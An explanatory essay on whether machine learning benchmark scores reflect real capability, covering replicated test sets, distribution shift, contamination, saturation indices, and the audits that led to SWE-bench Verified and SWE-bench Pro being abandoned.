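A sum in base 9 is less familiar than one in base 10, but it is also harder, so unfamiliarity or difficulty could explain a lower score. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by keeping the kind of task and replacing only the items. They create a second set of items by following the benchmark's original method as closely as they can, then test many models on both sets. If high scores came mainly from memory of the old items, or from years of tuning models to them, scores should fall on the new ones.

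### How to read the results

Researchers usually plot one point per model, with its score on the old items on the horizontal axis and its score on the new items on the vertical axis. A model that does equally well on both sets lies on the diagonal. If a model does worse on the new items, its point falls below the diagonal, and the vertical distance is the accuracy it loses. The slope of a line through the points shows how much of a gain on the old items carries over to the new ones. The ranking of models holds if the points fall in the same order on both axes.

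The slope matters most for the no-transfer claim, as this made-up example with four models illustrates:

| Old items | New items, slope of 1 | New items, slope of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 60% | 52% |
| 80% | 70% | 54% |
| 90% | 80% | 56% |

The models rank in the same order on both sets of new scores as on the old ones, and each new set has a correlation of 1 with the old scores because the points lie exactly on a rising line. But in the last column, a 30-point gain on the old items comes with only a 6-point gain on the new ones. A stable ranking or a high correlation therefore doesn't refute the no-transfer claim.

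### ImageNet and CIFAR-10

This line of research began in image recognition with *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). The team made new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Researchers had competed on both for almost a decade, often using the test images to choose between versions of a model. The team drew 2,000 new CIFAR-10 pictures from the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and 10,000 new ImageNet photographs from the same website as the originals, Flickr, and from a similar period. It also copied the labelling process, using two graduate students for CIFAR-10, which students had originally labelled, and paid online workers for ImageNet.

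The team divided the difference between a model's error on the old set and its error on the new set into three parts:

E_old − E_new = (E_old − E_D) + (E_D − E_D′) + (E_D′ − E_new)

E_D is the model's true error on the kind of image in the old set, and E_D′ is its true error on the kind in the new set. The first part, the adaptivity gap, measures how much tuning to the old test images has made the model look better than it is. The second, the distribution gap, measures how much harder the new kind of image is. The third is sampling error, which is about one percentage point for sets of this size.

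A single model's scores can't separate the first two parts, but a series of models can. Later models had come out of more rounds of tuning on the same test images. If tuning explained the losses, the later, higher-scoring models should have lost the most, and the slope should have been below 1. These are some of the results:

| Test | Model | Old images | New images | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
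| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet (the best) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| | Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (the best) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| | Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

Every model lost accuracy on the new images, but the ranking hardly changed, and none of the models in the table moved more than two places. Ten years of competition on the same test images had produced real progress, since each point gained on the old images came with, on average, 1.69 points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet.

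Recht and colleagues also took the slopes as a sign that better models were more robust. Better models lose fewer points partly because a model near 100% has little room to fall. The probit scale allows for this by replacing each percentage with the point on a bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. On this scale, the three CIFAR-10 models in the table lose almost the same amount, between 0.45 and 0.47, and the four ImageNet models lose between 0.31 and 0.36. Gains on the original tests therefore carried over roughly one for one to the new ones, which is strong evidence against overfitting, but the better models weren't clearly more robust.

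A simple model in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* would produce this pattern. It gives each classifier a skill s and lets the difficulty of the images follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The classifier's accuracy is then

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of x. With σ at 1, suppose the mean difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5. A classifier with a skill of 1 falls from 76% to 64%, and one with a skill of 3 falls only from 98% to 96%. On the probit scale both lose the same amount. A small increase in difficulty is enough to lower every score and preserve the ranking, even if no model has memorized anything.

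The difficulty of the new ImageNet images depended heavily on how the team filtered them. The team recorded the share of online workers who selected each photograph as an example of its class. In the main new set, this share averaged 73%, close to the 71% for the original images, and the average model scored about 12 points lower than on the original test. When the team chose only photographs that at least 70% of workers had selected, the drop was about 3 points. When it chose the most widely selected ones, the average model scored 2 points higher than on the original test. All three sets had correct labels, so a reasonable choice about how to clean the data could move scores by 14 points.

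In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found that even the main set was a worse match than it seemed. Only about ten workers judged each photograph, so the measured share who selected it was noisy. A pool straight from a search engine contains many unclear photographs, so one that seven out of ten workers select is often an unclear photograph that scored high by chance. The new images were therefore less clear than their measured shares suggested. After new measurements and a correction for this bias, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point loss remained unexplained, which means that much of the best-known evidence that models fail on fresh copies of a test came from a flaw in the copy.

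### The same pattern on other images

A fresh copy of an old test differs very little from the original. Later studies compared old scores with scores on images that differed more. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models on datasets including ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied scenes. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their scores on many pairs of datasets. In one pair, models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 classified images from 2016 to 2018. A straight line relating old scores to new ones on the probit scale accounted for 98% of the variation in the new scores. On ObjectNet, a similar line accounted for about 95%.

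Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". It is good evidence that gains on a test carry over to moderately different images. But nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new image by copying the labels of the most similar training images, also fall on these lines. A model can therefore fit the pattern by relying on resemblance alone, so the pattern doesn't show that better models have learned to handle images unlike any in the training data.

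Taori and colleagues also looked for models above the line. They defined a model's effective robustness as

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where acc₁ and acc₂ are its old and new accuracy, and β(acc₁) is the new accuracy that the line predicts. Most techniques for making models more robust gave ρ close to zero on these datasets. The main exceptions were models trained on much more data, which scored up to about 2 points above the line, though one model trained on 300 million images scored slightly below it. The exceptions fit the CLIP results, in which web-scale training data made sketches and paintings familiar to the model.

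One of their tests, ImageNet-A, produced a bend instead of a line. It contains only photographs that a model called ResNet-50 got wrong. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, whatever their ImageNet accuracy, but among stronger models, scores rose steeply with ImageNet accuracy. Someone who tested only the weaker models could have concluded that progress on ImageNet didn't carry over at all. The same could happen with Humanity's Last Exam, since its makers also selected questions that leading models got wrong.

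The line has exceptions. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue samples from some hospitals and tested them on samples from another. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and a model that relies on those differences can do well on samples from familiar hospitals but poorly on samples from a new one. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports cases in which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on unfamiliar data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause such a reversal.

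Average accuracy can also hide a reversal. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, used an algorithm to search test sets for groups of images on which better models did worse. Across 71,433 chest X-rays from an unfamiliar source, the correlation between models' old and new accuracy was 0.86, but on a group of 55,000 of those X-rays it was −0.60. The better models must have done so much better on the remaining 23% that it outweighed their worse results on the group.

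An algorithm that searches for a negative correlation will tend to find one by chance, but the team confirmed its results on models left out of the search. Group sizes varied widely. In a set of sketches, the largest group with a clear negative correlation made up only 6% of the images. An early version of the paper called the positive correlation "often" an artifact of averaging, while the published version by Salaudeen and colleagues says it "can be" one. Both versions support the masking claim, since the average score rose while performance on a large, identifiable group got worse.

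### New questions for language models

*Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Miller, 2022) applied the same design to text by rebuilding SQuAD, a test of questions about Wikipedia passages. The best scores on SQuAD had risen from about 50 in 2016 to over 95. On new questions about Wikipedia, Miller found no sign that researchers had overfitted the old ones. On three sets of questions about other kinds of text, every model did worse, but the old scores still predicted the new ones closely. Researchers may have avoided overfitting partly because many models make very similar mistakes, which leaves little chance to exploit a test's quirks by choosing between them.

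Large language models raised a new concern, that their training data might include the test questions. In 2024 the company Scale AI had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the new set, called GSM1k. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones of similar difficulty without help from a language model. One of the new problems is to find the price that six shares, bought at $40 each, must reach to make a profit of $24.

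The team started with 2,108 problems. A second person solved each one without seeing the answer, and the team discarded about a third because the two answers differed. This check probably removed some sound but unusual problems along with the faulty ones. The team then audited the rest for quality and dropped more problems so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's.

The paper took unusual care to check that the two sets were equally hard. When people tried to pick the one new problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a 15-minute test, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. The new set may therefore be slightly easier, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain any drop in scores.

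The worst-affected models lost about 8 points on the new problems. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models lost accuracy, while the Gemini, GPT and Claude models lost little or none. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's questions word for word also tended to lose more accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.6), which suggests that some had partly memorized the test. But memorization explained only a small part of their scores. Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved more than half the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

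The strongest models may have held up because their developers were more careful to remove test questions from the training data. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that these models had learned to solve such problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for just one model. Leaked answers also add little to a strong model's score, since a model that can solve 95% of the problems unaided can gain at most 5 points from them. A model that scores as well on the fresh test therefore probably can solve such problems, but it may still have trained on the old questions.

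GSM1k shows that GSM8K scores did not come mainly from leaked answers. Zhang and colleagues call its problems "novel" because they were not in any model's training data, but that data did contain similar problems. GSM1k's writers imitated existing problems so well that people could barely tell the two apart, and any large model's training data includes thousands of problems about prices and profits. Any faithful copy has this limit, because the more closely it matches the original, the more familiar its problems will be. A new set also doesn't stay fresh for long. The team promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, so newer models may have trained on it.

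### Problems written after the models

Contest organisers write new problems every year, so researchers can test models on them soon after each contest. *MathArena* (2025) reports results for more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven mathematics competitions held in 2025. It found substantial progress on problems new to the models, along with signs that leaks had inflated scores on older competitions.

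A test's recent date makes a leak unlikely but doesn't rule out a semantic duplicate. One problem in the 2025 AIME, an American math competition, was to find every number base b above 9 in which "17" divides "97", meaning that b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Soon after the contest, the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos found an older question on the website Quora about when b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, both questions can be solved by finding the divisors of 56, and a model trained on the Quora page would have had a clear advantage.

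AIME answers are whole numbers, so a model can get full marks with faulty reasoning. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tested 11 leading reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which requires full proofs. Human graders scored the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 25%, and every other model in the original comparison got below 5%, although such models were already doing very well on the AIME.

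This gap is poor evidence that the models failed because the problems were new. The 2025 AIME problems were also new, but the USAMO problems were harder and required proofs, which developers can't easily reward with an automatic check during training. Later systems also did well on new problems that required proofs. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental system had earned 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Those systems may have used far more computing power than the models in *Proof or Bluff?* did.

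*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) presents MathArena as a platform for evaluating models in mathematics. Such a platform can add new contests as old ones stop being fresh, but contests vary in difficulty, so scores may rise from one year to the next only because the newer contest was easier. The best way to compare old and new models is to test them on the same recent contest. Even then, an AIME has only 15 problems, so a single problem changes the score by almost 7 percentage points.

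LiveCodeBench Pro, which Zihan Zheng and colleagues released in June 2025, takes the same approach to programming. For its first version, the team collected 584 problems from major contests soon after each one, before many solutions could spread online. Medallists from programming olympiads labelled each problem by the skills it required. Without tools, the best model at the time, OpenAI's o4-mini at its high setting, solved about 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. Models did better on problems that called for a standard technique or careful coding than on those that depended on an original observation.

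The familiarity argument predicts that pattern, but later models have done much better overall. LiveCodeBench Pro rates models on a scale like the one for chess players. On that scale, o4-mini had a rating of about 2,100, and in February 2026 Google reported a rating of 2,887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under the usual chess formula, a player with that advantage would expect to take about 99% of the points in a match. The two ratings aren't strictly comparable, because Google ran its own test and the set of problems changes over time. An overall rating also doesn't show whether the gains extend to problems that depend on an original observation, since a newer model might have improved mainly on the standard ones.

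### Whether rankings survive

Moritz Hardt, who helped study training on the test task, thinks benchmarks are more useful for ranking models than for measuring them. In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems about his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he argues that rankings carry over surprisingly well from one dataset to another, while scores don't, even when the datasets are similar. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset made to differ from ImageNet in everything except size, and trained the main ImageNet model designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

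ImageNot tests model designs, though, since each design was trained on the new data before it was tested. The result shows that designs that learned better from ImageNet also learned better from other images. It doesn't show how well a model trained only on ImageNet would do on images unlike any it had seen, which is closer to the problem of novelty.

Hardt is less optimistic about today's language-model benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview from October, describes him as considering benchmarks "fundamentally broken" but fixable. One problem is that a worse model may rank higher because its developer prepared it better for the test. Another is that many benchmarks combine several tasks into one ranking, and adding weak models can change the order at the top.

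Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average place over three tasks. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on the third, so A's average place is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Then two weak models enter. They come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's places are now first, first and fourth, for an average of 2. B still averages 1.67, so it takes the lead even though neither A nor B has changed.

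Giving every model the same preparation for a test solves much of the first problem. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks. The original rankings often contradicted each other, even on benchmarks for similar skills. When the researchers first fine-tuned every model on the same examples for each benchmark, the rankings agreed much better, and almost perfectly within a single family of models.

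So language model rankings survive mainly when the models have had equal preparation. Such a ranking shows which models score highest after the same practice, and someone who wants to use a model as it comes may need a different ranking. Because a ranking shows only the order of the models, not the size of their gains, it can stay the same even when most of the gains fail to carry over.

### Why different benchmarks rise together

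Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt found that after models received equal preparation, the table of their scores was essentially "rank one", meaning that each score is one number for the model multiplied by one number for the benchmark. If three models have the numbers 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and two benchmarks have the numbers 100 and 50, the models score 50, 60 and 80 on the first benchmark and 25, 30 and 40 on the second. Each model's second score is half its first, so anyone who knows one score can work out the other.

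Epoch AI relies on a similar regularity for its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a steepness a for each benchmark, and predicts the score as

1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

This is the earlier formula for test items, applied to whole benchmarks with a steepness parameter added. It lets Epoch compare models that took different tests, as long as other models' results link those tests.

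The wide range of models probably explains much of why one number can summarise so many benchmarks, even though the original rankings in the train-before-test study often disagreed. Among children aged 5 to 15, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, but among children of the same age the correlation is weak. Similarly, a model from 2026 will beat one from 2023 on almost any benchmark, but the ranking of two models of similar strength may change from one test to the next.

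The comparison with children also shows why benchmark scores can rise together even if the benchmarks don't measure the same ability. Newer models usually have more training data, computing power and practice on benchmark-style questions. If most benchmarks draw on exams, contests and public code, broader coverage of that material in training could raise all their scores at once. An improvement in general problem-solving ability would produce the same pattern, so agreement among any number of such benchmarks can't show which explanation is right.

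Problems far from that material can provide a better test. A model's capability number should also predict its score on those problems if a general ability drives the common rise, but not if coverage does. In a small and mixed example, the six coding agents' scores on familiar benchmarks only roughly predicted their scores on esoteric languages.

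## What a saturated benchmark can hide

When the best models all score near a benchmark's ceiling, they may still fail most of the rare cases, so they may not have mastered the task, though people often conclude that they have. Some of the few remaining errors may also come from faults in the test.

### A measure of saturation

Mubashara Akhtar, Anka Reuel and colleagues studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They chose benchmarks that major developers often use in their own reports, and added others to cover more languages and formats. For each benchmark, they used the top five models' scores to calculate a saturation index, which measures how close those scores are to each other.

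The index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the gap that chance could easily produce. If s₁ and s₅ are their scores as fractions, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m)

where m is the effective number of test items. The index is then

S = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

The saturation measure equals 1 when the first- and fifth-ranked models tie and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. The team calls saturation "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9.

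Normally m would be the number of items, n. The team uses the square root of n instead, because its benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and it didn't want sheer size to dominate the results. This choice has a large effect. Suppose the top model scores 95% on a 500-item test and the fifth scores 93%:

| | Effective size of √500 (about 22) | All 500 items counted |
|---|---|---|
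| Standard error of the gap | 7.1 points | 1.5 points |
| Gap divided by standard error | 0.28 | 1.33 |
| Saturation index | 0.92 | 0.17 |

The same scores can make a benchmark either very highly saturated or only slightly saturated, depending on how many items the saturation index counts. On MATH-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a difference of five problems. The benchmark's index is 0.92, but it would be 0.14 if the index counted all 500 items.

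In its main count, the team found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, 14 of them very high. When the team recalculated the index with every item counted, the benchmarks stayed in roughly the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 kept the same label. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

A low index also doesn't mean that a test separates the best models well. By the usual 95% standard, a gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02. In the example, the first and fifth models fall short of that even with all 500 items counted. (The formula treats the two scores as independent. Both models answer the same questions, so an item-by-item comparison could detect a smaller gap.)

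The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are. The team defines saturation as a tie among the best models near the benchmark's ceiling, but it uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best models automatically count as near the ceiling on every benchmark. LiveBench, a regularly updated set of questions, has an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%. The team describes this as stagnation rather than a completed task, and a better kind of model might well score clearly higher than the others.

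### Age, size and secrecy

The team then tested which properties predict saturation. A benchmark's age and the size of its test set were the most consistent predictors when all the properties were analyzed together. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% had high or very high saturation, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant by itself, so the evidence for age comes mainly from the joint analysis.

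The effect of size is partly built into the index. With top scores of 95% and 93%, a test of 500 items has an index of 0.92 and a test of 5,000 items has 0.78, even though the gap between the models is the same. Larger tests distinguish models better, but the finding doesn't show that their questions stay difficult for longer.

Akhtar's team also compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose makers keep the test questions secret, and found no meaningful difference in saturation. If leaked answers were the main cause of saturation, private benchmarks should take longer to saturate. Secrecy would make little difference if the main cause were familiarity with exam questions in general, because models have trained on thousands of other sets of them.

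The result fits the familiarity claim, but it is very weak evidence, since only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been saturated, the difference wouldn't have been convincing, because four benchmarks picked at random from the 60 would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time.

The result has other possible explanations. Models may have become better at solving problems in general, which would raise scores on public and private tests alike. Private questions can also leak, since anyone who tests a model through a company's service sends that company the questions. Because the index measures only the spread of scores, a leak that helped all the top models equally might hardly change it.

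Question format made no clear difference either, as multiple-choice tests were about as saturated as tests that require a written answer. Benchmarks by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age, but the team treats this as tentative. It found documented quality problems, such as wrong answers or contamination, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks. Those 40 were more saturated than the other 20, but they were also about 20 months older on average, so it is unclear whether the faults contributed to the saturation or researchers had just had more time to find them.

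### How rare failures disappear

The weighted average in the first section showed how a high score can hide a weakness that the test has measured. A test may also have too few rare items to measure the weakness at all. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 500 items are of a rare kind, and a model passes all 10. If its true failure rate on that kind is f, the chance of passing all 10 is (1 − f)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

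f = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A model that fails about a quarter of such problems would still solve all 10 of these once in 20 tries. A perfect score therefore gives a 95% upper bound of 26% on a model's failure rate.

A 26% failure rate on rare items would barely affect the total score. Those items make up 2% of the test, so the failures would lower the score by about half a point on average, while chance alone moves a score of 95% on 500 items by about one point. But if a company gave the model 100,000 tasks a day with the same mix, 2,000 would be rare, and the model could fail 520 of them.

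Lowering the upper bound to 5% would take 59 rare items without a failure, and lowering it to 1% would take 299. If rare items stayed at 2% of the test, the test would need 2,950 items for the 5% bound and 14,950 for the 1% bound. These figures assume that all the rare items are of one kind. If the 10 items represent 10 different kinds, the model has passed only one item of each kind, and the upper bound on its failure rate for each kind is 95%.

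These bounds use only the results on the rare items. Someone who thinks a model's methods carry over from common problems to rare ones can reasonably expect a much lower failure rate, but the benchmark was supposed to help determine whether those methods do carry over.

### Separate scores for separate groups

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* recommends that benchmark makers report scores by subgroup, such as the skill an item requires, alongside the total. OpenAI did this when it released SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of the software-repair benchmark. Its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, then one of its leading models, solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the new set. The new set had a larger share of quick tasks, which could have raised the score even if OpenAI had not removed any faulty tasks.

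To check, OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a programmer would need to make the repair. Scores rose within the groups, most clearly in the two easiest, which had the most tasks. A change in the mix of easy and hard tasks alone would have left those scores the same, so the higher total came at least partly from removing tasks that had been impossible or unfair.

Reporting scores separately for each group of tasks takes a lot of work and needs large tests. OpenAI had 93 software developers label the tasks, but only 45 of the 500 it kept would take a programmer more than an hour. If a model solves about half of a group that small, the margin of error is about 15 points in either direction. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent groups and the usual 5% significance threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a difference that isn't real. Someone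 also has to think of the groups in advance, which is hardest for failures nobody expects.

A developer could also search the training data for each item's closest matches and report accuracy separately for items with many close matches, a few, or none. If the groups were equally difficult, similar accuracy across them would be good evidence that the model doesn't depend on close examples. Chen and colleagues did something like this when they sorted test problems by distance from a small training set.

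Anthropic published a narrower version of this analysis in 2026, in the system card (a report on a model's testing and safety) for Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 80.8% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic wanted to know how much of the improvement came from memory of the original repairs. According to *SWE-bench*, a web page that summarises the analysis, a checker built on Claude estimated the probability that each of the model's patches (proposed code changes) was memorized. The checker looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and allowed for overlap that any competent programmer would produce.

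Anthropic then removed the suspicious problems and compared the models on the rest. The main threshold removed 8–15% of each benchmark and shrank Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Mythos Preview had led by 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, so most of that lead remained. Anthropic concluded that memorization doesn't explain the improvement, although the results also suggested that Mythos Preview had memorized some of the harder problems. The results became unstable at the strictest settings, which left fewer than about 30 problems.

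The analysis is good evidence that the lead did not come from copying known repairs. But it shows little about whether the model had seen similar bugs before, because a model can write an original patch for a type of bug it has seen many times. The checker was also a version of Claude, and Anthropic says its detectors are imperfect. *How good is Mythos?*, an outside analysis, still lists possible memorization as a concern for the model's result on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type.

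Sorting items by similarity to the whole training set would be more informative, but only the developer can do it for a model with secret training data. The sorting would also need a measure of similarity that catches semantic duplicates.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified became a standard test for coding models soon after its release in August 2024. The best score reached 74.9% within about a year, then rose only to 80.9% over the next six months. In February 2026, OpenAI asked in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test.

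OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accepted only one particular solution. For example, one task asks for a diagram tool to recognise a certain kind of label in Python code. Its tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the task description, so a correct repair fails if it gives the function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. A task from the algebra library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three.

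The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, so it greatly overstates how common such faults are in the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, which is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit 362 of the tasks. That is still higher than the earlier estimate of 5–10% given in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI had described the error rate as relatively low, but it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

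OpenAI also looked for signs that models had been trained on the answers. It used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying the prompts to draw out details. All three (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task given only the task's ID number.

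Memory can help a model pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the web framework involved, had added a setting by that name in about version 4.1.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after concluding that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it. The evidence shows that models remember some answers, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many points this adds. Exposure wasn't new, since the repairs were public before the benchmark existed and OpenAI warned about contamination when it released the 500-task set. Exposure alone therefore can't account for the whole rise from 33.2% to 80.9%, though newer models may remember more of their training data.

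### Faults that lower scores and exposure that raises them

Faulty tests and remembered answers affect a score in opposite directions. If at least 16.4% of the tasks reject correct repairs, a model's score is roughly

0.836 × a + 0.164 × r

where a is its success rate on the sound tasks and r is its success rate on the faulty ones. A model that repairs every bug correctly but never guesses what the faulty tests want would score 83.6%.

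The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% could therefore have come about in very different ways:

| | Sound tasks solved | Faulty tasks passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 89.6% | 0% | 74.9% |
| Later model, better at repairs | 96.8% | 0% | 80.9% |
| Later model, remembers more answers | 89.6% | 36.6% | 80.9% |

In the second row, the model has eliminated most of its real failures, while in the third it is no better at repairing software than before. The total doesn't distinguish between the two cases, but separate scores for the sound and faulty tasks would.

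Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%, well above 83.6%. It failed only about 30 of the 500 tasks in an average run, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 that OpenAI considers faulty. Memory could explain some of those passes, and so could good guesses, since a model can often work out a likely function name from the surrounding code. Some of the faults may also have been less serious than the reviewers thought. Mythos Preview kept most of its lead over Opus 4.6 when Anthropic removed suspicious patches, which suggests that memory was not the main reason for the improvement.

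Scores can also rise because the harness improves. Scores went up significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its harness in February 2026 with new tools and higher limits on how much text a model could process. Its current harness also deletes each project's later history, so that a model can't look up the human repair. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks, because the other 16 don't run reliably on its computers. Differences between scores from different years may therefore reflect changes in the harness and the tasks used, as well as in the model.

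Even when no answers have leaked, some tests inflate scores by accepting poor repairs. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. They would have rejected many of them. The maintainers came from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and they may have rejected some patches that worked but were hard to read. Still, the result shows that passing the tests is an easier standard than producing a repair that a project would use.

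### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks, and OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases of models remembering its answers. On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too, and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined each one several times, with access to the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision, classifying 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and classified 249 (34.1%) as broken.

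Three of the four main types of fault usually lower scores: tests that are too strict, descriptions that leave out requirements, and descriptions that point to the wrong behaviour. The fourth type, tests that check too little of the requested change, raises them. The two reviews disagreed most about this type, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

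The two types of fault partly cancel out in the total score, but the figures still show that many "broken" tasks can be passed. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 tasks, so if 249 are broken, it must have passed at least 105 of them. Weak tests could explain up to 69 of those passes. The model therefore passed at least 36 tasks despite a fault that should have made them harder to pass. The agents' figures imply at least 26 such tasks. As with SWE-bench Verified, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

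The faulty tasks that the audit found can't explain the whole rise on SWE-bench Pro. The same tasks were there when the best score was 23.3%. If 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, they can account for at most 30 points of the 57-point rise, so at least 27 points must have come from sound tasks. The faults matter much more when comparing today's best models, whose scores may be only a few points apart.

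OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models. It says the faults arose because programmers wrote the original descriptions and tests for each other, often after long discussions that the model doesn't see. New tasks could avoid that problem, and their answers wouldn't be in older training data. But the tasks could still be familiar if the developers write about the kinds of bug they usually meet.

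### When saturation means mastery

If a benchmark is sound and covers a clearly defined skill, the best models may all score near the top because they have learned that skill. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* makes this point and describes saturation as neutral in itself. Saturation becomes a problem when the models still have weaknesses that the test can't detect.

New questions can help distinguish mastery from memorization. Results on GSM1k suggested that the strongest models had mastered problems like those in GSM8K. Anthropic ran a similar check on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. It found most of the questions and answers in its training data, which would normally be a reason to distrust the score. But when it changed 100 of the questions so that the old answers no longer applied, Mythos Preview and two competing models did slightly better on the new versions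 than on the originals.

Anthropic found many of the test images from another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, in its training data but couldn't easily write equivalent new questions. It left the score out of the system card because it couldn't tell how much training on those images had helped.

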